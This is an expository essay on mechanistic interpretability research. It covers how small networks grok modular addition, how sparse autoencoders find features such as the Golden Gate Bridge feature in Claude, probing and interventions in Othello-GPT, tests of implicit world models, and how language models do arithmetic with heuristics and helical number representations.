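From epoch 1,400 to about 9,400, the training and test losses barely moved, but the excluded loss rose because the network's answers to the training questions increasingly depended on the trigonometric method. The network's algorithm changed even though its training accuracy was perfect throughout.

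In the last phase, up to about epoch 14,000, what remained of the memorised solution disappeared, and the network's loss on test questions suddenly dropped. The general method had formed well before this drop. Until then, keeping only the key frequencies gave better results on test questions than the full network did, because the remaining memorisation was interfering.

### Why weight decay favours the rule

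These networks were trained with weight decay, the penalty that keeps parameters small. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, use it to explain why a network would replace a solution that already gets every training question right. With weight decay, training minimises

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared parameters)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Even at perfect accuracy, a network can lower the prediction loss by becoming more confident in its right answers. This requires larger scores and usually larger parameters, which raise the penalty. The best compromise gives more weight to circuits that produce large scores from small parameters. Varma and colleagues call such circuits efficient.

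Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. Each additional training question is one more answer to memorise, but the general rule already covers it. Suppose memorising adds one unit to the sum of squared parameters for each question, and the rule adds 500 units in total. Memorising then adds less than the rule with 100 training questions, but more with 3,800. The network still memorises first because training finds that solution faster.

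The researchers tested this by training some networks on random answers, which they could only memorise. As the training set grew, these networks needed larger parameters to produce the same scores, but networks that had learned the rule did not.

The theory also predicted an effect that nobody had reported. If a network has learned the rule and then continues training on a small enough subset of the questions, memorising the answers takes smaller weights than using the rule, so the network should go back to memorising. Varma and colleagues found that it did, and called this "ungrokking". Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other questions fell sharply from nearly perfect to nearly zero. As predicted, the strength of the weight decay did not affect the final accuracy. The rule had answered every question in the smaller set correctly, so the network can't have lost it because it fit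 the data poorly.

Networks trained near the threshold sometimes ended up with a mixture. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training questions, at least six finished with middling test accuracy, and one of these reached 83%. This is consistent with the theory but does not follow from it.

Nanda and colleagues' results with other moduli are consistent with the theory. Trained on 30% of the pairs, a network adding modulo 401 learned the rule immediately. Networks adding modulo 53, for which 30% is only about 840 pairs, never learned it at the original strength of weight decay but did at five times that strength. The need for stronger weight decay fits the theory less well, since Varma and colleagues expect the strength to affect how long grokking takes but not which solution is more efficient. The runs at the original strength may have been too short.

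When Nanda and colleagues trained networks without weight decay or any substitute, the networks memorised the training answers and never generalised. The excluded loss didn't rise, which suggests the trigonometric circuit never formed. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, worked in place of weight decay in some runs, but a penalty on the absolute size of the parameters did not.

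Other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, and Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent may itself tend towards efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does. Whatever causes grokking, fitting the training data doesn't determine which algorithm a network learns, since the memorising network and the adding network both fit it perfectly.

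### Did the network discover a feature?

These results support an argument that training can lead a network to discover features:

1. The training data contained no angles, sines or cosines. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, and the prediction loss depended only on the probability given to the right answer.
2. The trained network represents numbers by their sines and cosines at a few frequencies, and combines these by the rules for adding angles.
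3. The network's answers depend on this representation.
4. The resulting method correctly answers questions that were not in the training set.
5. Training to fit examples can therefore produce features and a method that nobody supplied and that are more general than the examples.

The interventions and the test accuracy strongly support the third and fourth premises. The second premise is an approximation, since it leaves out 5% of the variance in the scores, but that 5% isn't needed for the right answers.

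The first premise is true of the data, but people also chose the network's design, which affects what it learns. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, trained transformers on the same task after making one of two changes. The first fixed the length of the vectors in the residual stream, so that only their direction could carry information. The second made attention spread evenly over the tokens. With either change, training and test accuracy rose together, without the delay. But fixing the length of the vectors didn't help with another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, where the networks reached perfect training accuracy but didn't generalise in the time available.

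Weight decay is part of what training minimises, but including it did not amount to building in the rule the network found. The penalty depends only on the size of the parameters, not on angles or addition, and with few enough examples it favours memorising. The trigonometric method happened to be a way to answer thousands of addition questions with small parameters.

The sum of five cosine waves is literally a curve, and training fitted it to data. But nobody programmed the network to use waves, and "curve fitting" also leaves out what the curve does. It peaks at the sum of the two numbers, even for pairs that were not in the training data.

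"Discovery" here means only that the features came from training and not from the designers. It doesn't imply that the network understood the mathematics or that the mathematics was new, since the rules for adding angles are very old.

### Clocks and pizzas

Transformers don't always add in this way. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues called the method above the "clock" and found another, which they called the "pizza". McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe the difference. After attention, a clock network has the cosine and sine of the summed angle. A pizza network has the average of the two points on the circle:

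½(cos A + cos B, sin A + sin B)

This average still determines the answer. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, it is the point (−0.56, −0.27), in the direction 205.7 degrees from the centre. Doubling that angle gives 411.4 degrees, the same total as before. Another pair with the same sum modulo 7 can have its average on the opposite side of the centre, but doubling the angle removes this 180-degree difference. The averages of all such pairs therefore lie on one line through the centre.

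Unlike the clock method, the pizza method works poorly when two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, because their average is then close to the centre, where its direction is hard to read. The same two numbers may be close together on a circle with another frequency, so using several circles helps here too.

In the transformers that McCracken and colleagues studied, fixed, uniform attention is associated with the pizza method and learned attention with the clock method. Zhong and colleagues found both methods in the same network.

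McCracken and colleagues argue that the two methods are versions of one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem describes when a number can be identified from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Several numbers in that range meet each condition, but only the number 10 meets both.

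The network's circles narrow down the answer in a similar way. In the table for 3 + 5, the first circle gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, and the second to 1, 4 and 5. Only 1 gets a positive score from both. The theorem doesn't apply here, because 7 and 113 are prime and can't be split into smaller factors, but overlapping groups of candidates can still single out one answer.

This account predicts how many circles a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that m randomly chosen frequencies separate the right answer from every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

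m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For a modulus of 113, four frequencies have at least an even chance of giving a lead of 0.4. For a modulus of a million, 12 frequencies have at least an even chance of giving a lead of 1.2. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the researchers found the same pattern in trained networks.

McCracken and colleagues tested the account on transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. In most cases, they could replace the units' activations with idealised waves without reducing accuracy. The networks generally use a small number of frequencies, but those with a single hidden layer and no trainable table of input vectors use nearly all the available ones, and the researchers don't know why.

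The unified description seems right at a fairly abstract level, but clock networks compute a summed angle, while pizza networks compute an average. Whether they use "the same algorithm" therefore depends on how much detail the description includes.

### Multiplication, permutations and pictures

Modular multiplication at first seemed to require a messier method. Earlier researchers had applied the Fourier transform to networks trained on it and found that every frequency was present and no small set stood out. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that the earlier researchers had put the numbers in the wrong order.

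Multiplication becomes addition if one writes each number as a power of the same base. The powers of 3 modulo 7, starting with 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. To multiply 3 by 5, write them as 3¹ and 3⁵ and add the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1. This is correct because 15 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. The powers of 3 also run through all the nonzero numbers modulo 113.

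Nguyen trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 113 and arranged the numbers by exponent before applying the Fourier transform. With this ordering, four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 MLP units responded mainly to a single frequency, compared with none when the numbers were in ordinary order. The network appears to add exponents the way one adds hours on a clock. About 80% of networks trained from different random starting values showed this pattern.

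Nguyen doesn't report any interventions, so the evidence that the network depends on these frequencies is weaker than for addition. But the result is a reason for caution about treating a lack of visible structure as a sign of memorisation, since researchers may have looked for the wrong structure.

For other tasks, researchers have disagreed about the algorithm even in very small networks. Chughtai and colleagues extended the trigonometric method to any operation that forms a mathematical group, including combining rearrangements of objects. In their account, the network represents each element by a matrix and multiplies the matrices, as the addition network combines rotations. Different runs learned different sets of matrices. McCracken and colleagues report that a later team studied networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and concluded that they used another method,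 based on special subsets of the rearrangements.

In all of these experiments, the network chose among a fixed set of answers. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) instead trained a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. The task was addition modulo 23, with pictures of the letters A to W standing for the numbers 0 to 22. Given pictures of two letters, the model had to draw the letter for their sum. The training objective was a squared error on the route from noise to image and did not involve probabilities for possible answers.

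The training set contained 90% of the pairs, and the researchers kept each pair together with its reverse so that the model couldn't use order as a shortcut. When every letter had a single fixed picture, the model memorised first and generalised much later. Attention carried waves at four frequencies, and the next part of the network contained their products. These products combined according to the rules for adding angles along directions associated with the right output picture.

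This suggests that the trigonometric features come more from the structure of modular addition than from the particular loss. The test isn't fully independent, though, because the diffusion model was also a transformer and its attention can multiply in the same way.

Kim and colleagues then used 256 different pictures of each letter. The model did the arithmetic early in the denoising process and refined the picture later. It could correct a wrong letter only if the researchers put it in before a certain point in the process. The measured concentration of the model's internal frequencies predicted that point fairly well.

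### From addition to language

The network trained on modular addition is a counterexample to the claim that networks trained to fit examples can only store and blend them. This result doesn't show how often larger networks do anything other than store and blend. Modular addition has one short, exact rule, and the network was trained on the same 3,800 questions thousands of times. Text follows many loose rules at once, and some of what helps predict it, such as people's names and dates of birth, can only be memorised.

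The sudden improvement in grokking depends on there being a memorising solution and a general one, with no solutions in between. A language model has to learn spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and Varma and colleagues expect its many circuits to vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly training finds them. One would then expect the model to learn a mixture of general and memorised methods at different times.

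Large language models also see much of their training text only a few times. Nanda and colleagues came closer to this by training a network on five-digit addition with new questions at every step. The network almost never saw a question twice, so it had no memorisation phase. Its performance on training and test questions improved together, with a sudden advance as it learned each digit of the answer. Song and Ye also found that networks can learn a rule without memorising first. Grokking is useful mainly because the memorised solution and the rule appear at different times. Researchers have since found related wave-like representations of numbers in language models.

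Even in the toy task, the network learns less about numbers than it may seem to, because examples of addition can't show which symbol means "three". If we double every number modulo 7, then 3 + 5 = 1 becomes 6 + 3 = 2, which is also true, and the same works for every other sum. For addition modulo 113, Riemenschneider and Frank count 12,656 ways to relabel the inputs and answers that keep every sum true.

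In one experiment, transformers were trained on two "languages" with separate tokens for the same 113 numbers. When the only task was modular addition, the activations for the same answer in the two languages had an average similarity of 0.015, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The similarity rose to 0.843 when a second task was added, picking the larger of two numbers. That task depends on the numbers' ordinary order, so it rules out every incorrect relabelling of the numbers that addition allows. How well a network's representations match the things its symbols stand for can therefore depend on which relations appear in its training data.

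## Do language models represent what their text is about?

A list of sums doesn't show which symbol means "three", but ordinary text relates its words in far more ways. People who write about the Golden Gate Bridge mention its colour, its length and the city at one end. A network trained on their writing might learn something about the bridge, or only which words tend to follow which.

A word pattern links particular strings to particular continuations, as when "Golden Gate" makes "Bridge" likely. An internal variable is a quantity in the model's activations. Many descriptions of the same thing set it in the same way, and many different predictions use it. Suppose a model has to handle 100 ways of referring to the bridge and 50 kinds of question about it. It could need 5,000 links if it used only word patterns, one for each combination. With an internal variable, it needs only 150 links,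 100 from the descriptions to the variable and 50 from the variable to the answers.

### How sparse autoencoders work

Researchers rarely find such variables by examining single units, since a typical unit responds to many unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that aren't quite at right angles. Suppose a network with only two dimensions stores three features as arrows 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, reading along its arrow gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −0.5. Setting negative numbers to zero, as many networks do, removes these false readings. But if the first two features are both present at strength 1, each reads only 0.5. The scheme therefore works best when few features are present at once, as is usually the case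 in text. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a passage about the Eiffel Tower is unlikely to need features for quantum physics.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this overlap. It takes an activation vector x from the language model and tries to rebuild it from a few features on a very long list:

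fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ |dᵢ|

The first line gives the strength of feature i, using learned numbers eᵢ and cᵢ. The second rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a constant b. Training averages the loss over many activations. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features, so most features end up at exactly zero for any given token. Researchers name the features only after training, by looking at the text that activates them most.

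Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of these autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features never activated in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

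The features an autoencoder finds may not be the ones the model uses. Beckmann and Queloz cite evidence that a feature can split into several narrower ones or lose part of its role to another feature, and that autoencoders can produce interpretable features even from untrained networks.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

One feature in the largest autoencoder responded most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic, it was active on discussions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the autoencoder only on text.

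A feature for bridges in general, or for San Francisco landmarks, would respond to many of the same inputs. To measure how specific this feature was, Templeton and colleagues took about 1,000 examples that activated it and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well each one matched the proposed description. The examples that activated the feature strongly all matched well, but similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions also activated it more weakly. The researchers had picked this feature partly because it was easy to interpret, so it isn't a typical example.

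*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a response posted on LessWrong, objects that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. It says that the text has nothing to do with the bridge most of the time this feature is active. That is compatible with the scores, because weak activations can be much more common than strong ones, and someone who looked only at the strongest would miss them. The name describes what a high value of the feature means, but a low value may mean something else or very little.

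The researchers also raised the feature's activation to see whether it affected the output. Anthropic reported that Claude's responses began to focus on the bridge as the activation increased. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Without the change, it replied that it had no physical form. For a short time in 2024, the public could talk to a version of Claude with the feature turned up.

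So the feature can strongly influence what the model writes, although no real prompt would raise it to ten times its maximum.

### From correlation to representation

Millière and Buckner imagine spelling a word with block letters and throwing them into a pond. With the right equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word, because nothing in it uses the information.

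Beckmann and Queloz therefore adopt two further conditions, from work by Yetman and Williams. To represent the bridge, a feature must help cause the model's behaviour concerning the bridge, and the model must use it in a way that explains why that behaviour succeeds. They think amplifying the feature showed that both conditions hold. Amplification does show a causal influence, but a model that describes itself as a bridge is failing at its task, so this isn't direct evidence that the feature explains the model's successes. A better test would be to remove the feature and check whether the model gets worse at answering questions about this bridge but not about other landmarks.

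Some philosophers add that a representation must be capable of error. Suppose the feature responds to a photograph of some other red bridge. If a feature means whatever activates it, this one means "red bridge" and the response is not a mistake. Beckmann and Queloz answer with the selected-effects theory of function. If training kept the feature because responding to the Golden Gate Bridge improved predictions, its function is to indicate that bridge, and a response to a different one is an error.

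### Othello-GPT

When a text records a board game, researchers know exactly what position it describes. Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares where the players put their discs, so a reader has to work out the current colour of each disc.

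Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer based on GPT-2, called Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from such records, without giving it the board or the rules. As Beckmann and Queloz recount, it reliably produced legal moves, even when Li's team excluded from its training every game that began with a particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games.

The researchers then trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. Simple linear probes did badly, but more flexible ones had error rates as low as 1.7%. However, a flexible probe can compute part of the board state itself instead of reading it from the activations. Neel Nanda, who had led the study of modular addition, and other colleagues found that linear probes work almost perfectly when trained to classify pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white". The players alternate, so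 a direction for "belongs to the player about to move" stands for black on one turn and white on the next, and a linear probe trained to detect black on every turn would miss it.

Both teams also ran intervention experiments, which test whether a network relies on an internal board. Suppose white starts on D4 and E5, black starts on E4 and D5, and black opens with D3. This traps the white disc on D4 and turns it black, so white may now play C3, C5 or E3. If that disc had stayed white, the legal moves would be C5, E3, D2, D6 and F4. If the network relies on an internal board, changing only its record of D4 back to white should switch its predictions to the second set of moves, even though the list of moves it received is the same.

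Li and colleagues changed the recorded colour of discs, and Nanda and colleagues erased discs. In both cases, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. These experiments meet both conditions for representation better than the Golden Gate experiment does, because the network used the altered board to do its normal task correctly.

Beckmann and Queloz also found that the directions for neighbouring squares lie near each other and roughly reproduce the grid. This is weaker evidence, because they didn't test whether the network uses the arrangement, and Li and colleagues had seen a fainter version of it in probes trained on random transformations of the moves.

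### A board made of local rules

Lin and colleagues (2024) found that Othello-GPT relies on many narrow rules. One rule updates the network's representation of certain squares only when a player has just moved to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Others detect patterns that make a specific move legal. Some units track how far the game has progressed and favour moves that are common late in a game, such as those at the edge. Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that the network seemed to rely less on its representation of the board in the last few moves, and suggested that simpler rules take less computation once few squares remain.

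These findings are compatible with the claim that the network represents the board. The probes and interventions provide evidence about what the activations stand for, while the local rules describe how the network computes and uses them. A programmer could also write a board-tracking program as a long list of special cases. It would differ from a program based on the rules of Othello mainly by failing on any combination of discs that its cases didn't cover. Othello-GPT's success on the omitted openings shows that its rules work well beyond the games it was trained on, but not that they cover every position.

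### Good predictions from a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues developed tests for this kind of failure. They argue that a high rate of legal predictions is weak evidence that a model tracks a situation. In Connect Four, for example, players drop discs into seven columns that hold six discs each, so a program that ignores the game and calls every column legal will be right for at least the first six moves.

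Their tests compare pairs of move sequences. If two sequences lead to the same situation, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different situations, it should allow some continuation after one that it rejects after the other. In the bracket task, for example, it should allow the same continuations after "()(" and "(()", but different ones after "(((".

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models nearly always proposed turns that a driver could make, and they usually found a valid route. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' outputs contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over others. When the researchers forced the models to take detours, performance fell sharply. Models trained on random routes performed better on detours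 than those trained only on efficient ones, presumably because efficient routes rarely go through unexpected places.

Othello networks trained on random games also did well on these tests, while one trained on championship games did much worse. This complicates another of Beckmann and Queloz's arguments. They note that a network trained on championship games uses squares far from the move it predicts, and take this as a sign that it treats the board as a connected system. The test results suggest that a network can use more of the board without having a coherent record of it.

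In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and others trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' later positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two bodies' masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. A program that searched for a formula to match the transformer's outputs produced nonsensical laws that differed between samples of solar systems. Planets repeat their paths, so a model can predict an orbit by continuing the curve without representing any force.

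The force experiment tests what a model readily learns next, not what its activations contain, so a network might carry information about forces that a short period of further training fails to draw on. But the researchers found a similar pattern in Othello, where the boards that models reconstructed after further training were often wrong in ways that left the legal next moves unchanged. Training on next-token loss favours such errors because the loss penalises a mistaken disc only if the mistake affects a prediction.

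### Words that a model doesn't say

Board games and orbits are far from ordinary text. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a way to find variables that a language model can put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the vector at one layer affects the last layer, both at the same position and at later ones. The researchers average this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

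J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position t. Multiplying a vector by J_ℓ, and then by the table that turns final vectors into scores, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, so each token has its own direction at each layer. Averaging over prompts picks out a general tendency to make the model say a word now or later, because on a single prompt a change might favour the word for reasons peculiar to that prompt.

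One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations without changing anything else, and the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the "spider" direction simply contained some of the answer "8" by comparing swaps of the intermediate word with swaps of the answer itself. The intermediate swaps took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number.

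They also tested whether the model uses one variable for many predictions. Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a wider test of 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Country swaps worked best and number-word swaps worst. Separate word patterns for each pairing of country and question can't easily explain the successful swaps, since a single change altered several answers appropriately.

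The same information could also affect the output by other routes. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activations. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The researchers also removed the ten strongest directions of this kind at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. Accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell almost to zero in the most extensive version of the test. The model's ability to classify the sentiment of a text or find an answer in a supplied passage hardly changed.

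Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares these representations to the small part of human brain activity that is consciously accessible. The comparison is about function, and the researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly meaningless in the first third of the network. The directions it finds account for at most about 10% of the variance in the activations, and Gurnee and colleagues call the picture approximate and incomplete. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, although *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

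The experiments show that the model has an internal stand-in for an animal that the prompt describes but doesn't name, and that it uses this stand-in to reach an answer. They can't show that "spider" in the model connects to anything outside text. A sceptic could point out that the method is designed to look for words, and that "ants have six legs" is itself something people write.

### What a good compressor needs

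Another deflationary reply accepts these findings but denies that they are remarkable. A model that predicts text well must in effect compress it, and efficient compression requires internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the text. For example, a model that predicts brackets can't reach the lowest loss without some information about how deeply they are nested. On this view, researchers were bound to find something in the model that correlates with the Golden Gate Bridge, but the correlation doesn't make it about the bridge in the way a person's concept is.

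Beckmann and Queloz raise this objection themselves, which is why they require a feature to have the right causal role and to be capable of error. The objection is a good reason not to treat every correlated feature as a concept. But anyone who raises it accepts that good prediction requires variables for what lies behind the words, and so can no longer claim that next-token training produces only word patterns.

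But it doesn't tell us which variables to expect. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a model will learn to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if doing so improves its predictions. The taxi models predicted turns well with an impossible map, and the orbit model predicted positions well without the right law of force. How closely a model's variables match the world therefore depends on which mistakes would make its predictions of the training text worse.

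### Three tiers and a mixture of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz think some of these mechanisms deserve to be called understanding, by which they mean grasping connections. They distinguish three tiers of understanding. Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of one thing, as the Golden Gate feature does. State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts, or tracks a situation as it changes. In a simplified account of how a model stores a fact, one part of an MLP combines "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into a single feature, and the next part adds a feature for "in San Francisco". Their example of tracking change is Othello-GPT, whose record of the board changes with every move. Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a procedure that generates them, as in the network that learned modular addition.

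The evidence for the top tier is the least representative of language models, because the addition network wasn't trained on text. Beckmann and Queloz also cite circuits in larger models, but they don't claim that such models generally work at the top tier. They describe a language model as a "motley mix" of sophisticated mechanisms, memorised strings and crude rules.

A model can use several routes to recall even a simple fact. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of sports in general, including football. The name separately raises the score of basketball and lowers the scores of the alternatives. The model adds these two effects together to get its answer.

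Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate such mechanisms across a whole model. They looked for parameter changes that barely affect the average loss over many inputs, reasoning that the model needs the parameters involved only for particular cases. Removing that part of the model damaged its ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but left its ability to reason logically and answer questions using a supplied text largely intact.

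A model can contain a correct mechanism that doesn't always determine its output. Beckmann and Queloz cite studies of syllogisms in which researchers found a circuit that processes logical form correctly. But the models were still less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd, such as "all apples are vegetations", because other mechanisms responded to the content and outweighed the circuit. Addition is useful for studying how mechanisms combine, because researchers can compare each one's contribution with the right answer.

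## How do language models add numbers and break lines?

A language model that writes 158 after "226 − 68 =" might have memorised that answer, followed a general procedure for subtraction, or done something in between. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the mechanism in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They gave the models no extra training in arithmetic, because they wanted to know what ordinary language-model training produces.

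### Finding the arithmetic circuit

Each prompt had four tokens: a number up to 300, one of the four basic operators, another number and an equals sign. The answer was also a single token.

To find the components that produce the answer, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on "226 − 68 =", but replaced the output of one attention head or MLP, at one position, with its output from a run on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If that component matters, 158 should become less probable and 38 more probable. They measured the effect as

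E = ½ × [(P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158)]

where P is a probability before the replacement and P\* is the same probability after it. Suppose a replacement cuts the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05. The two terms are then 4 and 2, so E is 3. For a component that plays no part, E would be about zero.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the first MLP processes each number and the operator separately. A few attention heads copy the results to the equals sign, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20.

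The researchers then replaced the activation of each component outside this circuit with that component's average over all the arithmetic prompts. The circuit alone kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by how close the right answer's score came to the highest score of any token.

A circuit made of whole MLPs doesn't explain much, since each MLP in this model has over 10,000 units. So the researchers also patched individual units and found that about 200 per layer were enough for any one operator, or about 3,200 across the 16 layers that produce the answer.

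### Partial rules for 226 − 68

Nikankin and colleagues plotted how active each of these units was for every pair of numbers and checked which answers its output promoted. One unit was highly active on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Another responded when the answer was divisible by 8. Some units responded to only one of the two numbers, for example when it ended in 8, and these often supplied information to later layers instead of promoting particular answers.

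None of these rules is enough to answer "226 − 68 =", but several together can be. Suppose three rules apply: the answer lies between 150 and 180, its last digit is 8, and its middle digit is 5. The range rule is a real one from the study. The other two illustrate a type of rule that the researchers found, about particular digits of the answer. If each rule adds 5 to the score of every number that fits it, some of the scores are:

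| Possible answer | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Last digit is 8 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Middle digit is 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 10 |

Softmax turns these totals for the numbers from 0 to 999 into probabilities and gives 158 about 87%, even though the narrowest rule allows 31 different answers.

The researchers wrote a program to match units to rules like these. For each unit and rule, it compared the prompts that fit the rule with an equal number of prompts on which the unit contributed most. If the two groups overlapped by at least 60%, the program counted the unit as following that rule. It matched 91% of the top units to at least one rule. That figure depends on the threshold and on a list of rules that people drew up after looking at the plots, so the interventions are better evidence.

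The researchers switched off all the units for one type of rule. On prompts that fitted the rule, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than it fell on other prompts. In the simplified example, losing the last-digit rule would leave all ten numbers from 150 to 159 tied. The real model loses less accuracy because many rules overlap. The researchers also switched off units for several of the rules that fitted a particular prompt, which reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of units for rules that didn't fit.

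On average, more units had rules that fitted the prompts the model got wrong than the prompts it got right, so its mistakes were not due to a shortage of rules. But together, these units boosted the correct answer slightly less on the prompts it got wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. There are about 90,000 addition problems with numbers up to 300, too many for 3,200 units to hold one each, and each unit helps with many problems. But the heuristics don't amount to a method like column subtraction, which gives the right answer for numbers of any length. Together they are still a learned algorithm in the broad sense, but one that isn't guaranteed to work on new cases.

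The rules also seem to develop gradually. In versions of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, the researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method, unlike in the network that memorised modular sums before it learned to add. However, their analysis started at step 23,000 of 143,000, because that was the earliest version they examined that was good at arithmetic.

The account fits the Llama models best. The smaller Llama model got 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right, compared with 23% and 9% for GPT-J and 30% and 4% for Pythia. The researchers analysed prompts that the models answered correctly, so their results for GPT-J and Pythia describe how those models solve the minority of problems they get right.

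### Adding numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, seemingly reached the opposite conclusion. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers below 100, and added instructions to the prompts. Under these easier conditions, GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right.

The researchers began with how the models represent numbers. In GPT-J, nine quantities closely describe much of the activation for a number a: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 360° × a/T for T equal to 2, 5, 10 and 100. The number a gives a position on a line, and each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, which repeats every T numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase, so the researchers call the structure a generalised helix.

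Adding 36 and 59 on a circle means adding their angles. On the circle that repeats every 10, each step of 1 is 36 degrees, so 36 is in the same place as 6, at 216 degrees, and 59 is in the same place as 9, at 324 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after removing a full turn, which is the place for numbers ending in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, each step is 3.6 degrees, so 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4 degrees. These add up to 342 degrees, the place for 95. Using several circles helps, as in the network trained on modular addition, because the circle that repeats every 100 barely separates 95 from its neighbours and the circle that repeats every 10 can't distinguish 95 from 85.

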